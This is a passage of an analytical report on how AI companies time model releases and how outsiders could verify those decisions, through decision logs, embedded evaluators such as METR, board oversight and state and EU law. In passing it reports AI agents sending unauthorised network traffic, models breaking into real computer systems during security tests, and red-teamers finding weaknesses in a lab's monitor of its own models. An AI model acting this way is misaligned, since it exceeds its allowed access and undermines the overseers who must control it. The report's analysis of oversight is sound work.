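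In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) used a forecasting model to estimate the effect of such delays over several generations of AI. If companies applied the 14-day wait throughout a period of rapid self-improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months. The six-week delay to Anthropic's pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues, though Lifland thinks that figure is slightly too low. These estimates are medians with wide uncertainty, and Lifland works for the AI Futures Project, which favours a much greater slowdown. If they are roughly right, Anthropic's 14-day wait could affect the pace of AI more than its more widely publicised pretraining delay.

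### Where does safety work end?

Tech Trenches objects that nobody is known to check the 14 days or record which jobs used the new model. Anthropic also decides for itself what counts as exempt safety work, which is hard even for an honest company because it could call the same project safety work or capability work. For example, OpenAI found that its long-horizon model forgot instructions during long tasks. Training it to remember them kept it within its limits for longer, but a model that remembers instructions is also a better product and research assistant.

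Dropping the exemption would avoid that problem but create a worse one, because people need to use a new model to test and contain it. Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge which projects qualify. Anthropic already has embedded evaluators, who could do this if staff had to classify each project before it started and log the jobs that used the model. Without a log, the evaluators would have to rely on what researchers remembered and chose to mention.

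The effect of the 14-day wait also depends on when it starts. Anthropic's staff used early versions of Mythos Preview while the company was still developing the final one. If the wait begins only when training ends, researchers might use a snapshot for capability work before then. If it begins with the first usable snapshot, it might be over before the final version exists. The rule would be much stricter if it covered every snapshot until 14 days after training ends.

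Amodei's proposed law has a similar weakness because it would apply only to models with "significantly greater capabilities". A company could improve its models in small steps, each too small to start the wait. Lifland's estimate assumes that every improvement starts a wait, an assumption he calls generous. An agency could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last model that completed a wait.

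A stronger objection to the pretraining delay is that smaller research continues, so Anthropic's researchers can use the six weeks to find better methods for the January run. Amodei expects this to make up only part of the lost time, and the delay can still serve its security purpose even if the company catches up. Neither measure stops staff from using a new model for other work, such as writing ordinary product code, so the risk of unauthorised actions inside the company remains.

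### Four dates instead of one

A full account of a model's timing would include the dates when training starts, when staff first use the model, when selected customers get access and when everyone does. Many of these dates are missing from the public record for 2026.

| Model | Start of pretraining | First internal use | Limited release | General release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Not public | 24 February | April | 9 June, as Fable 5 |
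| OpenAI's long-horizon model | Not public | Date not public, access paused and partly restored by 20 July | None by 20 July | None by 20 July |
| GPT‑6 Astra | Not public | Not public | 3 September | Planned for the following days |
| Anthropic's next model | Moved from November to January | Not yet | Not yet | Not yet |

First internal use may need more than one date, since a small test group, the whole staff and the researchers building the next model can each get access at different times. The gaps between dates also matter. If Anthropic starts pretraining six weeks late but keeps the original release date, it has to make up the time somewhere, and may do so partly by shortening testing. Moving the release back six weeks as well would preserve the time for testing.

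## Which disclosures would show how much each factor weighed?

A full list of the dates on which a company trained, used and released a model would not be enough to measure any delay, because it would leave out the release date originally planned. Outsiders also rarely see what the company knew at each point, or which options it rejected, such as a limited release or a longer wait.

Tech Trenches makes this objection to Anthropic's pretraining delay. Amodei gave the original start month, November, only when he announced that the company had moved it to January, and nobody outside will see the training run begin. Tech Trenches concludes that no one outside Anthropic can check the schedule. That may be slightly overstated, since METR's staff worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and could have come across the schedule. But METR's 5 November report was about how fast Anthropic's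 models were improving.

A planned date also has to be realistic. Suppose a company's teams usually finish a month after their target. If managers postpone a target by six weeks for safety reasons, the model may come out only two weeks later than it would have without the postponement.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, called the pauses of summer 2026 a good first step. But he told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing", not just ad hoc decisions to slow down. Outsiders can't verify a delay without a record made before it began.

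### Conditions and dates fixed in advance

Before testing starts, a company could write down which results would lead it to release the model, restrict it or wait. Ziosi and colleagues note that under established risk management standards, organisations are already expected to set such criteria at the planning stage. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on who controls frontier AI, compares this to medical trials, in which researchers define success before they see the results.

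Written criteria would show whether a bad result could have changed the launch. But a company could choose a pass mark it knows the model will reach, perhaps because staff have already run the test informally, so the record should include informal runs. Publishing the exact pass mark for a hacking classifier might also tell attackers roughly how many attempts get through.

Companies can have good reasons to change their criteria. Karnofsky (2024) argues in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that AI companies should develop risk management as they develop products, by releasing early versions and improving them, because mature methods could take decades. If he is right, a revised criterion is not by itself a sign of competitive pressure. He suggests critics look at how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they list open questions and eventually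 resolve them. For a particular launch, it also matters whether the company changed the criterion before or after it saw the test result.

A dated log of planned and actual launches, with a reason for each change, would show whether each launch moved earlier or later, and by how much. Readers could also use it to check some of Anthropic's claims about itself. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the company has tried to prioritise "caution over speed and prudence over profit". Mowshowitz quotes Amodei's later claim, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that Anthropic has given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead at many points. Readers could count those occasions in the log and compare them with the launches for which Anthropic found a problem but kept the date.

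A company could manipulate the log by recording release dates it doesn't expect to meet. If it writes down 1 June while expecting 1 July, it can later announce a month's delay for safety without releasing any later than it expected. Readers could detect this over time, because the company would also miss its recorded dates when it had found no safety problem.

Future launch dates are commercially sensitive because rivals could time their own launches around them and customers might put off buying until the next model comes out. Most of this risk disappears once the model is on sale, so a company could publish the log a few months after each launch.

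The company could still use a hash function to prove that it had not rewritten the log in the meantime. A hash function turns any document into a short fingerprint, and changing a single character of the document changes the fingerprint. If the company publishes the log's fingerprint in May and the log itself in December, anyone can check that they match. If the log contained only a date, someone could guess it by trying every day of the year, so the company would have to add a long random number to the log before fingerprinting it. The rules would also have to allow only one fingerprint per decision, because otherwise the company could fingerprint ten different plans and later reveal the most convenient one.

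### What the decision-makers knew

Disclosing when each finding reached the decision-makers would settle some open questions. For GPT‑6 Astra, it would show whether OpenAI's executives knew before launch day that the model had done worse than GPT‑5.6 Sol in AISI's exercise. A date reveals almost nothing about a finding that has to stay secret. But executives can arrange to hear bad news late, and staff can bury it deep in an appendix, so the record should also include the summary the executives received.

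Sometimes nobody understands a finding when it first appears. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised network traffic from the company's AI agents in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. A company that logged only one date could honestly choose either month, so it should log both when the first sign appeared and when someone understood what it meant.

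Testers' hours and access are easier to disclose, and companies already publish some of this information, as OpenAI did for Apollo. But a single total can mislead if it adds a thousand hours of automated testing to ten hours of a specialist's work. Companies would find it harder to inflate the figures if they reported working hours and model runs separately and stated which version each group tested. These details would reveal little to a rival, though naming individual testers could make those people targets for hackers.

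Written objections and managers' replies would show whether a qualified person wanted to wait and why managers disagreed. The objections would need dates because, as Rosenbacke and colleagues point out, one that staff log after the decision shows only that somebody heard it, not that it could have changed anything. Managers can also fill the record with minor objections that are easy to answer.

The main drawback of disclosing dissent is that people may stop writing it down. Staff who expect their memos to appear in a newspaper or in court may raise their concerns by phone instead. Rosenbacke and colleagues would keep objectors' names from the public so that junior employees can object without being punished, but would name whoever overrode a warning. They acknowledge that too much personal exposure leads people to choose whichever decision is easiest to defend, much as a surgeon can keep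 a low death rate by refusing the sickest patients. They would therefore have reviewers judge how someone made the decision rather than how it turned out.

### Rivals and waived rules

A decision paper that recommends an earlier launch because of a rival's model would be the most direct evidence that competition affected the release date. It is also the easiest evidence to avoid creating, because managers can write "market conditions" instead of naming the rival, or discuss the rival without keeping a record. Records that never mention rivals are therefore weak evidence that rivals did not matter.

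A rival can also appear in these papers for safety reasons. Ziosi and colleagues find companies judging marginal risk against baselines that include competitors' models, human performance and the company's own previous model. The safety team might therefore cite the same rival model in its risk assessment that the sales team cites to argue for a faster release. A useful log would record who mentioned the rival and what they recommended.

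Publishing these papers in full would reveal what a company knows about its competitors and how it plans to respond. The company could instead publish a list of proposals to change a launch date because of a rival, with the date of each proposal and whether managers accepted it.

A list of every rule the company waived or changed would reveal much less confidential information, because safety frameworks are already public. Changes to them can still be hard to find. In September 2023, Anthropic promised to define ASL‑4, one of its numbered levels of danger and safeguards, by the time it reached ASL‑3. It released Claude Opus 4 with ASL‑3 protections in May 2025. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had dropped the promise without highlighting the change in the main version history of its policy. A marked-up PDF linked from the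 same page did discuss it.

Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and pointed to a revision from October 2024. It also said its current policy defined the capability thresholds for ASL‑4, though Obsolete notes that the original promise also covered detailed warning-sign tests. The revision came seven months before the launch, so the case does not show that Anthropic changed the rule to release Opus 4. A list of waivers would have included the dropped promise and the first model affected. A company could keep entries off such a list by reinterpreting a rule instead of waiving it, so the list should also include new interpretations.

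### The same launch with two decision records

Suppose a company launches a model on 18 June, nine days after its main rival does. The company announces that it found a weakness in its misuse classifier, worked on it and tested the model again before the launch. Both invented records below are consistent with that announcement.

| Entry | Record if the finding moved the date | Record if the rival moved the date |
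|---|---|---|
| 4 May: condition for release | Classifier blocks at least 98% of test attacks | The same |
| 4 May: planned launch | 4 June | 2 July |
| 26 May: test result | Classifier blocks 93% | The same |
| 27 May: result reaches the chief executive | She moves the launch to 18 June for repairs | She keeps the date, because the repairs fit the schedule |
| 10 June: response to the rival's launch the day before | Sales team asks to launch at once, and she refuses | She moves the launch to 18 June to limit lost sales |
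| 15 June: second test | Classifier blocks 98.4% | Classifier blocks 96.5% |
| 16 June: dissent | None | Head of testing asks for the original date, and she answers that monitoring will catch the remaining attacks |
| 16 June: waivers | None | She lowers the pass mark to 96% for this launch |

The finding delayed the launch by 14 days in one case, and the rival's launch brought it forward by 14 days in the other. The condition for release, the first test result and the day it reached the chief executive are the same in both. If a company published only those entries, outsiders would learn a good deal about the model's safety but not what set the launch date. To tell the two cases apart, they would need the planned date and the reason it changed. The waiver also shows that the rival's launch lowered the safety standard, which the dates alone would not reveal.

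Even if the finding seemed to have moved the release date, the chief executive might have known in May that the rival would launch on 9 June and welcomed a reason to see the rival's model first. Documents from before 27 May that mention the rival could confirm or weaken that suspicion.

### How many launches would it take?

One record can explain one launch, but it cannot show how much weight a company usually gives each factor, since one date fits many weightings. An estimate requires comparable launches with and without a serious finding, and with and without a rival's launch shortly before. Suppose another invented company's logs show these average differences from the planned date:

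| | No recent rival launch | Recent rival launch |
|---|---|---|
| No serious finding | 5 days late | 3 days early |
| Serious finding | 19 days late | 11 days late |

A serious finding adds 14 days and a rival's launch removes eight, regardless of whether the other has happened.

Real averages would be less tidy. Suppose ordinary causes, such as server trouble, shift launches by a standard deviation of 14 days. If the company has n launches in each of the four groups, the estimated effect of either factor has a standard error, or typical random error, of

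14 / √n

days. By a common rule of thumb, an effect should be at least twice its standard error before anyone relies on it. The 14-day effect of a finding would then require four launches in each group, or 16 in total. The eight-day effect of a rival would require about 50.

Anthropic made five launches between January and mid-June 2026. At that rate, 16 launches would take about a year and a half, and 50 would take more than four years. The five American companies together would make 50 in about 20 months, but treating their launches as one sample would require assuming that all five weigh the factors alike. If serious findings are rare, the groups will be uneven and the estimate will need still more launches.

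Even with more launches, a table of launch dates would leave out the strongest effects of risk findings, because a cancelled model such as GPT‑6.1 Astra never gets a launch date. It would also leave out any problems that testers missed because they were rushed, which would make competition look less important than it was. And a company that revises its rules every few months may weigh findings differently by its fiftieth launch.

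Records of individual launches can answer a narrower question sooner, which is whether a failed test can delay a launch despite competition. One such delay would be enough to show this if a rival was already selling a similar model and the company had written down the pass mark and the planned launch date beforehand.

### What companies already disclose

System cards are most useful for their findings. Companies publish them after deciding to release a model, and use them more to justify that decision than to record how they reached it. The unflattering parts, such as Apollo's caution about its own tests of Astra, are the most credible because a company has little reason to invent them. Some cards also give useful dates, such as the first day of internal use for Mythos Preview, but they usually omit the planned launch date and the options the company rejected.

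Anthropic's risk reports come closer to explaining a decision because the company weighs benefits against risks in them. However, the August 2026 report that Amodei links to in his September essay is a redacted version. Some redaction is necessary, but readers cannot tell whether a missing paragraph was about a weapon or about a schedule that would embarrass the company. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that companies give a reason for each omission and say how long it will last.

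According to Ziosi and colleagues, the European Union's code of practice requires companies to explain in their model reports why they went ahead with a release. That is useful, but the explanation need not cover why they chose the date. A company could give the same reason for a launch in May or July, that it judged the remaining risk acceptable, and this could be true even if it had cut two weeks from its tests.

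Prospectuses are better evidence of commercial pressure. CBS News reports that Anthropic's ran to 335 pages, nearly a third of them about risks. Mowshowitz reads it as telling investors that the company's business will lose to rivals if it does not achieve recursive self-improvement. That explains why Anthropic might hurry, but it concerns the company's whole strategy rather than a particular launch.

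In the prospectus, Anthropic also described four models that had reached real computer systems during security tests, in sessions of 10 to 34 hours, according to NDTV. NDTV calls these failures previously undisclosed, but they closely resemble four incidents that Rosenbacke and colleagues describe from Anthropic's earlier announcements, so perhaps only the details were new. Anthropic then suspended some of its hacking tests for unreleased models. This may have delayed a launch if Anthropic waited to resume the tests, or meant that a model launched with less testing if it didn't. A log of planned launch dates would help to show which happened.

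Court documents can be more revealing than any of these, because a court can force a company to hand over emails that its staff wrote before anyone knew how a launch would go. Executives may also have to answer questions under oath. But lawyers ask for what helps their case and show the court the most damaging parts, so the published emails are not a fair sample. Release timing is also at most a side issue in a case like Musk v. OpenAI, in which Elon Musk accused the company of abandoning its nonprofit mission. An email about fear of a rival would help explain a particular release date only if it discussed that launch. A lawsuit over harm from a particular model would be more informative, since the plaintiff would want to know when the company learned of the flaw and whether anyone had asked for more time.

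### Two papers on recording decisions

Ziosi and colleagues list unsolved problems and the people best placed to work on them, but deliberately propose no solutions. One problem is how to make decisions about internal deployment transparent, which they assign to companies' safety and policy teams, outside evaluators and regulators. Another is when a safety case is suitable for justifying a release. They warn that a safety case cannot rule out unknown risks and may create a false sense of safety.

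Ziosi and colleagues also say that risk registers, which list the risks an organisation has identified, should include the assumptions behind each entry and a history of changes. Such a register would show if a company had downgraded a risk shortly before a launch. But they leave recording and reporting in general out of the paper to keep its scope manageable, so it offers little guidance on what a full decision record should contain.

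Rosenbacke and colleagues are much more specific. They want every organisation that builds, funds, regulates or deploys frontier systems to answer three questions in public:

- Who inside the organisation can say no, and who answers for saying yes?
- Who outside checks the decision, and what can they do when they disagree?
- What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

Rosenbacke and colleagues accept an answer only if it includes a named person, a date, a number that somebody else can measure, and a power to stop that someone has used or tested. A company that has never stopped anything may say so. The number could be how many decisions staff challenged or how many changed as a result. They consider the number of changed decisions more informative than the number of stops, because frequent stops can mean either careful supervision or poor control earlier on.

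Before acting on each consequential decision, the company would record who supplied the evidence, who objected and what they said, who decided, and whether anyone could still stop or undo the decision. It would add the outcome later. The public would get a summary, and a supervisor would keep the evidence. The record would also cover earlier choices, such as which tests to run and which incidents to treat as minor, because these can make a release almost inevitable before anyone formally approves it.

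To answer the third question, each company would publish how long it took to build a model and how long an independent team took to check it. Suppose one model takes 120 days to build and 30 to check, and its successor takes 80 to build and 60 to check. Checking time has risen from a quarter of building time to three-quarters. Rosenbacke and colleagues treat such a change as a warning but set no limit, since a good review may take longer than training. They worry more about "review debt", the unresolved problems that a company carries from one model to the next.

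A company would also state in advance which checks it must complete before each major step. If a review needs 60 days and the company launches after 40, outsiders can see that it did not wait for the review to finish. Companies could game the figures by starting to count building time late or declaring a review complete too early, so the paper calls for raw logs and a public note of every change in the counting rules.

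Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions, and the authors concede that no theory they cite establishes that their measures would work. They ask whether a decision to stop would hold if competitors continued, but their decision record has no entry for the planned release date or for a rival's influence. If a chief executive overrode a warning to launch before a competitor, the record would contain her name and the warning, but not necessarily her reason. Two more entries, for changes of date and for any rivals that managers considered, would fill most of that gap.

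## Who outside the release team can check or stop a release?

Directors, invited experts, government officials and courts could all check a company's decision to release a model, but they need to see the evidence while it can still affect the release. The company can keep a complete record of its decision without showing it to anyone. Stopping a release also requires authority over the company, and few of these groups have both that authority and timely access to the evidence.

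### Boards and the people who appoint them

A company's directors can normally overrule its managers, including on a launch. OpenAI said in September 2024 that a safety committee of its board could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. The committee now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. It is unclear how often, if ever, the committee has used this authority. When OpenAI held back GPT‑6.1 Astra, its head of safety systems explained the decision, and the company said its researchers had raised the concerns.

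Directors also depend on managers for information. OpenAI's board learned of the unapproved GPT‑4 test in India from an employee. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of the company's staff threatened to leave, and he returned within a week. This suggests that directors would struggle to hold back a model that the chief executive and most of the staff wanted to release, although the dispute was not about a particular launch.

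At Anthropic, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust usually hear about a risk report after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it. The trust's main power is to choose a majority of the directors. Anthropic designed it so that the trustees would have no financial stake in the company. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August 2026 risk report, the trust had not used its right to request an outside review for that report.

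The trust also has less control over the company than its power to choose directors suggests. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that the founders hold a special class of shares that will let them largely run Anthropic indefinitely, and that they and the employees together can overrule the trust. The trust takes over only once enough founders have left.

The trustees have no routine veto over a launch. If they concluded that a model was too dangerous to release, they would have to appoint directors willing to overrule or replace the chief executive. The founders and employees could then overrule the trustees, and the model might be on sale before the dispute was over. Founders and employees own shares, so they have a financial reason to favour a launch. Some employees might still side with the trustees, since staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were among the people who told reporters in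 November that unreleased models worried them.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that embedded evaluators check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of both finished models and the training process. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside large banks. Under his proposal, the evaluators could observe a release decision but not block it.

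Six employees of METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, now have Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they have roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams. Their access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and company practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute publicly as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment.

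Launch plans are not on the list of excluded material, so METR could in principle learn when Anthropic first planned to release a model and why the date changed. Legal privilege might keep some of this from METR, because companies often bring lawyers into sensitive discussions, and a lawyer might well attend a meeting about whether to launch ahead of a rival despite a failed test.

Other evaluators get less access than METR, the only organisation in the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is setting up. Those in the middle tier will see more than those in the lowest and can publish without approval, subject to the same kind of redactions. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier, where evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. In October it was reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report. Anthropic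 said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after that review.

METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though AI companies give it access to their models and free usage, according to METR's *Featured Research*. Donors fund it, and METR's *Updates* reports commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. METR could still lose its access to models after a harsh report, because Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. CNA reports that both companies sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic became more open as the talks went on.

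OpenAI has promised a similar arrangement. In a narrower test, one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to detect misbehaviour by its own models. METR reported in October that they had found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic in March and found several there too. Weak monitoring is a reason to delay internal deployment as well as a launch, but each company decided for itself what to do about the vulnerabilities.

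Mowshowitz praises both companies for giving evaluators access, but argues that neither gives them as much as an employee has. Even a company with nothing embarrassing to hide could have reason to limit access, because it has intellectual property to protect.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic's progress

METR's November report on the pace of Anthropic's research came from a separate project that the two organisations had begun before Amodei committed to embedded evaluators. It shows that an outside body can learn a lot, though little of that may reach the public.

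Over about 11 weeks, Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power, staff surveys and internal documents about research that AI had done on its own. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff members, though not about particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive. These details come from METR's own account, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

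METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR acknowledges the public has to trust METR's judgement more than is ideal because of the heavy redactions. Anthropic can require only narrow redactions from the embedded evaluators, so their reports may contain more of the evidence.

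Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the evidence was commercially sensitive and that publishing it could show other developers how to go faster. The second reason has some merit, because faster rivals would increase the risks METR is worried about. But a reader of a redacted paragraph cannot tell which reason applied. Competition can therefore limit what the public learns about risk even when it doesn't affect a release date.

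The published version still contained facts that outsiders rarely get. It described three unreleased models whose training had ended in July, August to September, and September to October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The oldest had been finished for at least three months when the report came out. METR used codenames that differ from Anthropic's internal ones, so readers cannot easily match the models to later launches. They also cannot tell whether a safety problem, a product decision or ordinary testing had held a model back.

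METR also compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with a private version and other internal data. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR needed the non-public material to reach this conclusion.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold for a dramatic acceleration of research, based on her reading of the company's policy and her colleagues' report. If she is right, and Anthropic also had a clear lead over its competitors, its policy would require it to delay until it had a strong safety argument. But Anthropic decides whether it has crossed the threshold, and METR cannot make it wait.

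McCandlish promised that Anthropic would provide an analysis within weeks, including how the company measured up to its own policy. Amodei announced the training delay and the other new measures 25 days after METR's report. The report may have encouraged these measures, but it was probably not their only cause, since McCandlish had already mentioned new safety steps on the day the report appeared.

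Some of METR's reviews come too late to affect the release they concern. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026 and argued in its February risk report that the model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) published its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* on 8 May and wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." METR did not conclude that the model was dangerous, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public text, but customers had already been using the model for three months. METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, when a bad result might still have delayed the launch, and published a summary on launch day.

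### What the law requires

California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, has been in force since 1 January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they review risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and say how far they involved outside evaluators. The law does not set a level of risk at which a company must delay a release, and no official has to approve a launch. If a company's framework lets managers release a model despite a bad finding, they can do so without breaking the law.

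The fine for a violation is at most $1 million. By the rough estimate from Anthropic's third-quarter results, a week's delay could cost the company about $46 million in profit, so the maximum fine is less than the profit it could lose in four hours of delay. A company may still comply to protect its reputation.

Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 that is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Mowshowitz takes this as evidence that a company will, if necessary, submit one document for the law and keep another "for real". A less cynical explanation is that if the state can fine a company for breaking its own promises, the company's lawyers will want the official document to promise as little as possible, and the company can keep its more ambitious rules elsewhere. Either way, the document with legal force is likely to reveal less about when the company would hold back a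 model.

SB 53 also protects employees who work on the risk of serious safety incidents. Their company may not punish them for telling the authorities, or certain people within the company, about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or a violation of the law. Large developers must provide an anonymous way to report such concerns internally. These rules would help an employee who knows that the company hid a dangerous test result, but they might not help one who knows only that managers cut testing from three weeks to one because of a rival, unless the cut broke the company's framework. The rules do not cover disclosures to journalists, which is how the public learned of the complaints about GPT‑4o and o3.

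The version of New York's RAISE Act that the state legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned large developers from releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and a court could have considered whether a company should have waited. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on changes with legislators. The amended text closely follows California's law and no longer contains the ban. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

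Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits. An auditor who sees internal documents could discover that staff had skipped a test the company's framework requires, while someone reading only the published framework could not. But an audit against the company's own framework can't require more than the framework does. If the framework sets no minimum testing period, the company could cut its tests to a few days to respond to a rival's launch and still pass.

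The European Union has more power over releases. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Companies can use the voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Those that sign it give the Commission's AI Office a report on a new model's risks and safeguards by the time they release it in Europe, with a short extension in some cases. They do not need the office's approval to launch, but the Commission can demand documents, test a model and call on the company to restrict or withdraw it.

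A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue. Anthropic took in $28.5 billion in the second and third quarters of 2026 alone, so a fine based on that year's revenue could exceed $850 million. By the same rough estimate, that equals the profit lost in about 18 weeks of delay, so this fine gives the company a much stronger reason to comply than California's does.

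### The White House accord and the Fable 5 order

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. But it could put some pressure on the companies, because all six made the same promises and critics can compare how well they keep them.

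In June the government had used much stronger means. A Commerce Department order led to the suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for foreign nationals, and Anthropic extended the suspension to Americans, perhaps because it could not reliably tell which customers were foreign.

The order exempted American users, which suggests that the department relied on its power over exports. An order meant to protect the public from an unsafe product would have had little reason to exempt them. Under US export rules, giving a foreign national access to controlled technology can count as an export even inside the United States.

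The 19-day suspension of Fable 5 shows that the US government can take a frontier model off the market almost at once, even without a law on AI releases. The government acted three days after the launch, although it had helped test the model's safeguards beforehand. If those tests had uncovered the jailbreak that Anthropic understood to be the reason for the order, the release might have been delayed instead of interrupted. The order also gave other companies little guidance on which weaknesses would lead the government to act again.

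### Amodei's proposed law

In November, Amodei set out five principles for a federal law:

- Companies would have to assess the risks of their models.
- They would have to test their models and submit to audits.
- They would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- Speed limits would prevent full recursive self-improvement.
- The government would help to pace frontier development more generally.

The speed limits include a proposed wait before a company may use a new model for research. Amodei also wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they comply with the new law.

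Mowshowitz supports most of this but doubts that mandatory risk reports would work against a company that wanted to get around them. He doesn't know how to specify a report that xAI, Meta or Anthropic itself couldn't easily game. A company could, for instance, test its safeguards only against unskilled attackers and then report truthfully that every attack had failed. He also asks who would audit the reports and decide whether they were good enough.

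Embedded evaluators are a partial answer, as Mowshowitz acknowledges. METR had seen Anthropic's internal data, so it could tell that the company's public report understated the pace of research. An evaluator could also find out which attackers a company chose for its tests and which it left out. This works only if the evaluator is willing to publish criticism. A law could make that easier by letting an agency assign evaluators, so that they would not need the company's goodwill to keep their access.

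Assigning evaluators does not rule out regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators end up serving the companies they are supposed to restrain. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of pursuing capture by spreading fear. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, disagreed, judging that the company's leaders sincerely believe in the dangers they describe. But people who sincerely fear AI can still favour rules that suit their own company, and the draft bill Anthropic promoted in Congress would have set a very demanding standard for halting a model.

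Capture can also happen gradually, as evaluators who share an office with a company's staff for years come to see its problems as the staff do. This may have happened in banking, the precedent that Amodei cites. Carmen Segarra, an examiner whom the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had assigned to Goldman Sachs, said the New York Fed fired her in 2012 for refusing to soften a critical finding. The New York Fed denied this, and a court dismissed her lawsuit. Rotating evaluators would reduce the risk, though each new one would need time to learn how the company works.

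### Which checks would reveal the reasons, and which would change the date?

An outside check can show how much risk findings and competition each influenced a release decision. It can also change the decision by attaching penalties to a careless launch or blocking it.

| Check | What it could reveal | Could it change the release date? |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to publish | Risk findings, but not the original launch date or the influence of rivals | A little, if the company fears embarrassment |
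| Audit | Whether the company followed its own rules | Only if failing the audit has consequences |
| Embedded evaluator | Both factors, if the evaluator sees launch plans and may publish them | Indirectly, through persuasion or publicity |
| Power to block a release | Little, unless officials have to explain their decisions | Yes |
| Liability for harm | Internal emails and plans, but usually years later | Yes, if the company expects to pay |

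The invented stopping model gives a rough idea of how long liability, or an agency with the power to block, could delay a release. If delay costs $50 million a week, the company tests for 3.5 weeks when it bears a tenth of the harm and would test for seven if courts made it bear a fifth. An agency that counted all the harm would hold the release for 15 weeks.

But the agency has to judge the risk correctly. If it believed the initial risk was 5 percent when it was really 0.5 percent, it would impose 15 weeks of testing, although 3.5 weeks would have been enough. The effect also depends on whether engineers are allowed to keep improving the model during the wait.

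Liability lets the company decide when to release its model, which it usually knows more about than an official does. It works less well for disasters whose damages no company could pay. A lawsuit also usually requires that someone has already been harmed, so a reckless release that happened to cause no harm would not normally lead to a court case.

A law could combine disclosure with the power to delay by requiring a company to wait for an embedded evaluator to publish its review before releasing a model. METR's criticism of the argument about Claude Opus 4.6 would then have come before the launch. But each week of review would cost the company tens of millions of dollars, so the evaluator would face the same pressure to finish quickly as the companies' own safety teams. A minimum review period, set by law before the evaluator started work, would reduce that pressure.
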